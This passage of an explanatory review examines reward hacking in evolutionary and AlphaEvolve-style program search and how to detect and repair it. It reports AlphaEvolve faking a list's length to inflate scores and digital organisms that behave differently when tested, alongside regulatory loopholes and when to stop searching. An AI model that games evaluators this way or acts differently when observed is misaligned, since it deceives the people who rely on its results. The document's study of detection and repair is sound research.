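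The two effects can also reinforce each other. If a grid rewards unfamiliar wording, a complete rewrite is more likely than a small edit to land in an empty cell, so the archive would keep more rewrites. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and switching to rewrites when the search needs more structural variety, though on their evidence that variety comes with a higher risk of exploits.

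Small edits don't rule out exploits that follow from the scoring rule. In a third task, a program had to balance work among the many "experts" inside a large language model. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of them. The researchers then required the program to include at least one copy of each expert.

### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating", and another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort.

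In one case, AlphaEvolve defined a new type of list and redefined its length. If an evaluation function uses the list's length to count the points in a solution, a program could return a list that contains 10 points but reports a length of 1,000. The evaluation function would give the wrong score even though it was unchanged, as AlphaEvolve requires. An evaluator that handles objects made by the candidate needs to check their type as well as their contents.

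Before an experiment starts, a separate language-model agent checks the set-up for known loopholes. Bäuerle and colleagues say that this agent caught common loopholes, but that new exploits still emerged during the search. Users often found the new exploits by looking at pictures of the solutions, since the programs could be more than a thousand lines long. They would run a short experiment, see what went wrong, change the set-up and start again.

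The mathematicians' experience is good evidence that exploits are common in this kind of search. But AlphaEvolve uses MAP-Elites and islands, and nobody in the study used a version without them, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of the archive.

### Comparisons with and without archives

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran the kind of experiment that could isolate the archive's effect. They began with a simple search that always modifies the best program so far, then added parts of OpenEvolve in stages, including a larger pool of parents, occasional random choices from the whole history, a MAP-Elites grid and islands. They tested 30 methods, including a separate series based on tree search, on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem. Within each combination, every method had the same budget.

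Their main results are scores, not numbers of exploits. The complete OpenEvolve-style versions ranked lowest. They estimate that the best of five runs with such a version had about a 3% chance of beating the simple search on most of the 12 combinations, compared with 91% for a method that modified the best program 80% of the time and a random program from the history otherwise. After correction for the number of methods tested, no method was reliably better than the simple search.

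A lower score could mean that the archive spread the budget too thin, or that it produced fewer exploits with inflated scores. The second explanation probably accounts for little, because the average final scores stayed below 100%, with no sign of anything like Vesper's 10 billion. Gupta and colleagues have released the scores of more than 3.1 million generated candidates. Any impossible values would appear in those scores, but finding an exploit with a believable score would require the programs themselves.

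Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs with four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The closest measure to an exploit count in their main results is overfitting on programming-contest problems. They took the programs that had raised the best score on the public tests and scored them again on private ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

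A contest organiser would probably reject a program that works only on the public tests, so some of this overfitting may count as exploitation. But the four systems also differ in how they choose parents and write prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their archives.

Peng and colleagues audited 90 runs on two scheduling and packing tasks and found no case of a program or agent gaining access to the evaluator or the hidden test problems. Their agents could write and run their own experiments, so the ability to run code doesn't always lead to tampering. But all three methods in the audit used MAP-Elites grids and islands, so there was no method without them for comparison.

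Ishibashi and colleagues, who also ran OpenEvolve on the circle problem, provide the nearest comparison with a search that had no grid. OpenEvolve generated about 1,500 programs per run, and its highest score was 2.54. With the same stronger model and no detection, Vesper generated roughly 450 to 750 programs per run and reached scores above 10 billion. Here, only Vesper, the system without a grid, had an inflated top score. But that could easily be because Vesper's agents were able to read files, run code and correct their own mistakes, while OpenEvolve's model had to write each change in a single response.

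## Whether finding more exploits is a diagnostic benefit or a hazard

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve learned how to improve their set-ups from the exploits it found. An exploit that appears halfway through a long, unattended run is less welcome, because many later programs can descend from it.

Joel Lehman has written in support of both views. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, suggests that quality-diversity search could reveal rare but important failures that testers would otherwise miss. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can reliably control such a creative search. The two papers are compatible because the first mainly concerns a search that produces tests, while the second concerns a search whose products people want to use.

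### From aircraft brakes to software testing

The diagnostic view goes back at least to Robert Feldt's braking programs. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, it hooks a cable attached to two drums, and a computer decides how hard to brake them. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations to produce a good program, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator and found an overflow that hid enormous forces. A counter that holds numbers up to 65,535 overflows in the same way, returning to 0 at 65,536.

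Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, tried to make software more reliable by having several different programs vote on each decision. This works only if the programs fail in different situations. He made them differ by changing the settings between runs, such as which mathematical functions a program could use. He ran each of 16 combinations of settings five times and kept the best program from every run. The 80 programs failed on an average of 13% of 10,000 test landings, so he had presumably closed the overflow loophole by then.

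The worse programs failed in varied ways, but the ten best tended to fail on the same landings. A vote among three of these ten beat the best of the three in only 41 of 120 combinations. Feldt also warned that the evaluation environment was "a single point of failure", because it scored every program. If the overflow had remained, all 80 programs could have relied on it, and a vote among them would have approved a disastrous landing.

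The programs turned out to be more useful for studying the problem than for making software fault-tolerant. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, analysed 400 of them and used the results to question the requirements. No program exceeded the cable's force limit, so a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. Some programs were better at limiting the pilot's deceleration but worse at stopping the aircraft in time, and others did the reverse, which showed the client a choice the requirements had left open. According to the abstract of Feldt's thesis, which appears in Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Robert Feldt*, the method "did not show much potential for use in real fault-tolerant software".

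Lehman and colleagues report that later researchers came to see this work as an important early step towards search-based software engineering, which uses optimization for tasks such as finding bugs. The overflow itself came from a search for a high score, so it doesn't show that diversity pressure was necessary. The case for diversity came later. Mazouni and colleagues point out that a test often reports only pass or fail, not how close the program came to failing. A search for the worst failure then has nothing to guide it, but novelty search can still look for situations unlike those it has already tried. Lehman cites work by Goldsby and Cheng that used novelty search to probe a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks.

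### Several loopholes before any repair

Researchers usually patch one exploit and then search again, and Lehman notes that the new search may turn up a different exploit. A search that returns several exploits at once could save some of these rounds. The hockey experiment is the best evidence that this can happen, since exclusion produced many scoring strategies without anyone repairing the goalie in between.

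Suppose the goalie has six weaknesses and each takes a week to repair. If each search reveals only one, the repairs take at least six weeks, however many developers are available. If all six are known at once, six developers could start on the same day. They might also notice that two of the weaknesses have the same cause, as two very different failures did in Fontaine and Nikolaidis's robot arm.

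However, a varied collection doesn't always contain varied loopholes. Go-Explore found the same bug in run after run, and adding one category to the ImageNet classifier defeated most of the fooling images. The first repair can also make the list of exploits out of date. A change that stops one shot may move the goalie and open another, so developers have to search again after making repairs. Rewarding diversity can reduce the number of rounds of search and repair, but probably not to one.

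### Recognising an exploit

Fuchs and colleagues say their method can't distinguish an exploit from a high-scoring strategy the designers intended, so hockey experts still have to review the list and decide which results are exploits. The researchers add that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them, which limits how much a rule written in advance can help. Once the experts have approved a strategy, they can exclude it from the next search. The agents will then earn nothing for finding it again, and nobody will have to review it twice.

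Recognizing an exploit can require more expertise than the people running the search have. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters were delighted with the high-scoring layouts. But the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them.

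Language models are not yet a good substitute for such experts, judging by SocioHack, the experiment with simulated regulations. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did well when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, but badly when the loophole depended on an ambiguous procedure or on how two institutions' rules interacted. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one might do better.

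The test meant to catch an exploit can also miss it. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they appeared slow in the tests.

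### Whether repairs hold

Ofria first tried to fix the problem by giving the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could then still copy itself faster than its rivals. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors in the normal environment.

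Other repairs worked the first time. In the video game NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. The developers fixed the bug in the game engine, and the robots went back to walking around the walls. In another experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, so the networks evolved to eat every other item without using what they saw. Putting the items in random order solved this.

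The difference seems to lie in what the repair removed. Random ordering removed the pattern the whole trick depended on. Ofria's random inputs removed one clue that an organism was in the test, but an organism still gained just as much by passing the test and speeding up afterwards. Many SocioHack patches had the same weakness.

Poudel and colleagues chose the better kind of repair for CacheCraft, the project in which programs scored well by keeping every token. They treated the exploit as a sign of a missing check and kept using the search. A program that picks tokens one by one must now return exactly the permitted number of distinct tokens, all from the prompt. The evaluator rejects any other output as invalid before scoring it. This should stop every program that keeps too many tokens, whichever line of code causes it.

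It is hard to check that a repair has worked, because a second search may miss an exploit that still works. Fuchs and colleagues ran their method from two random starts against the same goalie, and each run found at least one strategy that the other missed. Suppose a run has a 60% chance of finding a certain exploit while it still works. One run that misses it after the repair would be weak evidence, since 40% of runs would miss it without any repair. Five runs in a row would all miss a working exploit only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but at 14 hours a run they would take nearly three days.

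Fuchs and colleagues conclude that human testers have to imitate the strategy themselves, and they advise against relying on replays of the agent that found the exploit. Trained agents depend so closely on the goalie's exact behaviour that a slight change may stop them from scoring, even though a person could still use the same trick.

An archive of programs is easier to recheck. After CacheCraft's repair, for example, anyone could run all the stored programs through the new evaluator and see which it rejected. This would find every copy of the old exploit, including copies in niches that nobody had looked at. It wouldn't reveal variants that the archive didn't contain.

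### Archives that feed something else

Finding more exploits can be a hazard because people often build archives to use what is in them. A damaged robot picks a gait from its repertoire, a training program learns from stored examples, and an evolutionary search draws its next parents from the grid. In each case, an exploit can do harm before anyone has looked at it.

Suppose a robot tries its stored gaits in order of simulated speed, and the 20 fastest all depend on a fault in the simulator. It will fail 20 times before it reaches a gait that works, and it may fall and damage itself on the way. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, to come from this step between simulation and reality. They suggest studying it cheaply by evolving candidates in one simulator and then testing them in a second,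 more accurate one. Used as a filter, the second simulator would catch exploits that depend on a fault in the first, unless it has the same fault.

Whether exploits help or harm as training data depends on how they are labeled. The images that fooled the ImageNet classifier were useful when Nguyen and colleagues put them in a separate category. If someone had automatically collected the same images as extra pictures of starfish and baseballs, the next classifier would have learned the wrong labels. Lehman proposes using evolution to find situations missing from a limited training set, which would also help only if someone obtained the correct answers for them.

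An archive can help when a person chooses the solution, because single-objective search may return only an exploit, whereas an archive may also contain a solution that performs the intended task. An archive doesn't offer this advantage when the next stage automatically selects the highest-scoring solution.

The archive can also be worse than single-objective search. Suppose the best design overall is legitimate, and the only exploits are weak ones that win a few niches for very tall robots. Single-objective search returns only the legitimate design, but an archive also returns the exploits, and a system that draws on every niche will eventually use one.

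### Control over the search

Some researchers worry less about particular exploits than about losing control of what a search produces. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives for the whole system but doesn't specify individual products. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) similarly warns that guidance suited to an early stage of such a system may stop working later, so people have to keep updating it.

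This concern applies more to systems that invent their own tasks than to a MAP-Elites grid with a fixed score and fixed descriptors. Selecting by score isn't an especially reliable way to control behaviour either, as Sims's toppling creatures showed. Still, a designer who rewards behaviour for being different is less able to predict the results than one who rewards distance travelled, though both are sometimes surprised.

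Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman propose a test they call selective discovery, which would measure how much control is possible. The search would use the 1,000 image categories of the Innovation Engine, with some listed as wanted and others as forbidden. It would have to find high-scoring images for the wanted categories without ever finding one for a forbidden category. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to find as many behaviours as possible without testing a single robot that hits a wall.

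Goal switching would make the first version difficult. If the route to a good image in a wanted category runs through a forbidden one, the search has to find another route or miss the image. Nobody knows for certain how a candidate will behave until it has run, and if its behavior is forbidden, the search has already broken the rule. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman suggest that related categories might help steer the search away from forbidden ones, but they present this as a research question and offer no results.

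### Too many results to review

Reviewing an archive takes longer as the number of niches grows. The six-legged robot's repertoire had about 13,000 gaits, and watching each for ten seconds would take 36 hours. Lehman describes fatigue as a known obstacle when people choose which candidates to breed, and it probably affects people who inspect them too.

Random sampling helps find only common exploits. A sample of 300 gaits would probably include an exploit that occupies 1% of the niches, but it has only about a 2% chance of including one that occupies a single niche, like the elbow walk. Checking the highest-scoring gaits first would find the strongest exploits but miss weak ones that filled otherwise empty niches, which are the kind that diversity pressure is most likely to add.

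Exclusion produces much shorter lists, because each new strategy has to differ from the previous ones by an amount the reviewers consider meaningful. The hockey developers had about ten strategies to watch. The drawback is computing time, which grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. For testing, this is probably a good tradeoff, since computers can do the repetitive work and expert reviewers are expensive.

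### Lists of working exploits

A list of exploits also helps people who want to use them. Fuchs and colleagues didn't reveal which of their strategies the developers judged to be exploits, so that players couldn't take advantage of them. Liu and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing historical loopholes that were already public.

Even so, a search through old rules can lead to loopholes that are still open. One of the regulations governed competition between brand-name and generic drugs in the United States. The first patch in that run stopped companies from repeatedly delaying a generic drug, 30 months at a time, a loophole Congress had closed in 2003. The run then limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches restricted tactics that Congress had only considered restricting as of 2026.

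The model may have read about these reforms and bills in its training data, so this isn't strong evidence of discovery. But such a list could help a legislator decide what to fix next, or a drug company decide what to try. Liu and colleagues recommend using this kind of search to test rules before they take effect, with human experts checking every loophole. The timing matters a lot because nobody can exploit a rule until it is in force.

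The usual reply is that a loophole exists whether or not the designers look for it, and if they don't, someone else may find it. This is persuasive for a game or a law that millions of people are already trying to beat. It is less so for an obscure loophole that nobody would have found without a large search, because publishing it lets others exploit it without doing that search.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman point to two fields that have faced this problem. Security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and scientists who study defences against biological weapons must balance secrecy against warning the public. In the hockey case, for instance, the developers could publish the method at once but hold back the exploits until they had repaired the goalie. Ecoffet and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well these lessons apply to automated search.

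### What a search that finds nothing new shows

Testers eventually have to decide when to stop looking for exploits. Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next sample will be of a new type, but diversity pressure makes that estimate unreliable. Even if the last thousand candidates revealed no new type of exploit, many types may remain.

The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose work on the German navy's Enigma cipher The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses to introduce it. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, quotes the version that Good published in 1953:

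chance that the next sample is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the number of samples. If an ecologist catches 100 insects and 5 species appear only once, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 5%.

This works because any of the 100 insects was equally likely to be caught last. The last insect would have been a new species only if no other insect in the sample belonged to its species, which is true of 5 of the 100. So about 5% is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next insect will be a new species.

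*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The species could be the paths that inputs take through the program. If a million inputs reveal no error and 20 paths appear only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, since an error would count as something new but most new things aren't errors.

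The hockey game shows what the estimate leaves out. The 20 ordinary training runs produced 9 snapshots and 11 backhands. No type appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. With only 20 runs, the true chance of a new type could easily be a few per cent, but another ordinary run would probably produce one of the same two shots.

The search with exclusion then found eight more strategies. The estimate could still be right, because it was about what the next ordinary run would find, not how many strategies the game allows. Ordinary training favors whatever scores best, so it might produce the same two shots in a thousand more runs even though the other eight strategies were available.

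The formula fails in the opposite way for the search with exclusion, where it overestimates the chance that the next agent will find a new strategy. In the longer run, each of the first ten agents found a different strategy. Every type had appeared once, so the estimate was 10/10, which makes another new strategy certain. The eleventh agent didn't reach the 10% scoring rate needed to count. The full run of 30 agents produced 19 strategies. Treating the 11 failures as one more type gives an estimate of 19/30, or 63%, although only three of the last ten agents had found a strategy.

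The formula assumes that every sample comes independently from the same distribution. Exclusion breaks this assumption because each discovery changes the reward for the next agent. Repeats are rare because they earn nothing, but the formula counts their rarity as evidence of many undiscovered types, so its estimate is too high. Novelty search has a similar effect.

An archive can also make the estimate too low. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new parts of the program and alter them to make further inputs, much as MAP-Elites breeds from its elites. Böhme tested the standard estimates on one such fuzzer, running it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found that they became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that they substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers.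 An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run many times longer.

Böhme and colleagues explain that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. The same should be true of an exploit that needs a stepping stone. Suppose a loophole can appear only among the offspring of one unusual robot, and then in 1 offspring out of 50. The chance of finding it is zero until the search finds that robot, and 1 in 5,000 per evaluation once the robot is one of 100 elites. An estimate made just before that moment could not account for the change. Böhme and colleagues developed new estimates to correct for this in fuzzing, but an archive with a different rule for choosing parents would need its own correction.

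A simpler solution is to repeat the whole search from independent random starts and count each complete run as one sample. Because a run can find several types, the formula changes slightly. The number of types found in only one run, divided by the number of runs, estimates how many new types the next run will add. If five runs leave four types that were each found in only one run, a sixth run should add about 0.8 new types. Repeating the search takes a lot of computation, but the method works however the candidates within a run influence one another.

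The answer would still apply only to that search, with its descriptor, budget and evaluator. Feldt gave a similar warning about the braking programs. The programs, which had no general memory for storing earlier readings, did badly with light, fast aircraft, but he thought programs with such a memory might find different landings difficult. A search that finds nothing new is therefore good evidence that the search should be changed, but much weaker evidence that the evaluator is sound.

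### The conditions that decide the matter

Whether extra exploits help or harm depends first on whether anyone inspects the results before using them. The hockey strategies went to developers, who could watch each one, but an exploit in a grid of programs can become a parent of new programs within seconds, before anyone inspects it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that dangerous discoveries become more dangerous when a system acts on them immediately.

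Inspection is of limited use if nobody can repair the evaluator. To repair theirs, Poudel and colleagues needed only a check on the program's output. William Punch's collaborators found their model of carbon atoms harder to fix, and they ended the collaboration after the second exploit. Both exploits had revealed real faults in the model, but the collaborators wanted a new molecule and had no use for finding another fault.

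The remaining condition is that the search can't damage anything outside itself. Lehman writes that an exploit in a simulation may do little harm beyond wasting the experimenter's time. Outside a simulation, finding a harmful behaviour can mean carrying it out. A cleaning robot may have to break a vase before it learns not to, even if its score correctly penalizes breakage.

Running candidates on a computer isn't automatically safe either. The GenProg program that deleted the target files damaged the experiment. In a 1997 class tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by placing a piece extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. The harm was limited to an experiment and some lost games, but a candidate that can delete files or exhaust another program's memory should run where it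 can't affect anything valuable.

When all three conditions hold, as in the hockey game, a search that finds more exploits is a better testing tool. A robot's repertoire of gaits often meets none of them, because the robot chooses a gait by itself, no simulator is perfect, and any fall happens in the real world. For such a robot, a smaller set of gaits that someone has checked may be safer than a large archive.

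When people can't fix a bug, they can sometimes filter out the solutions that exploit it. The Go-Explore team had no practical way to repair *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s game that other researchers also use as a benchmark. But they could filter their archive because they knew which routes relied on the treasure-room bug.
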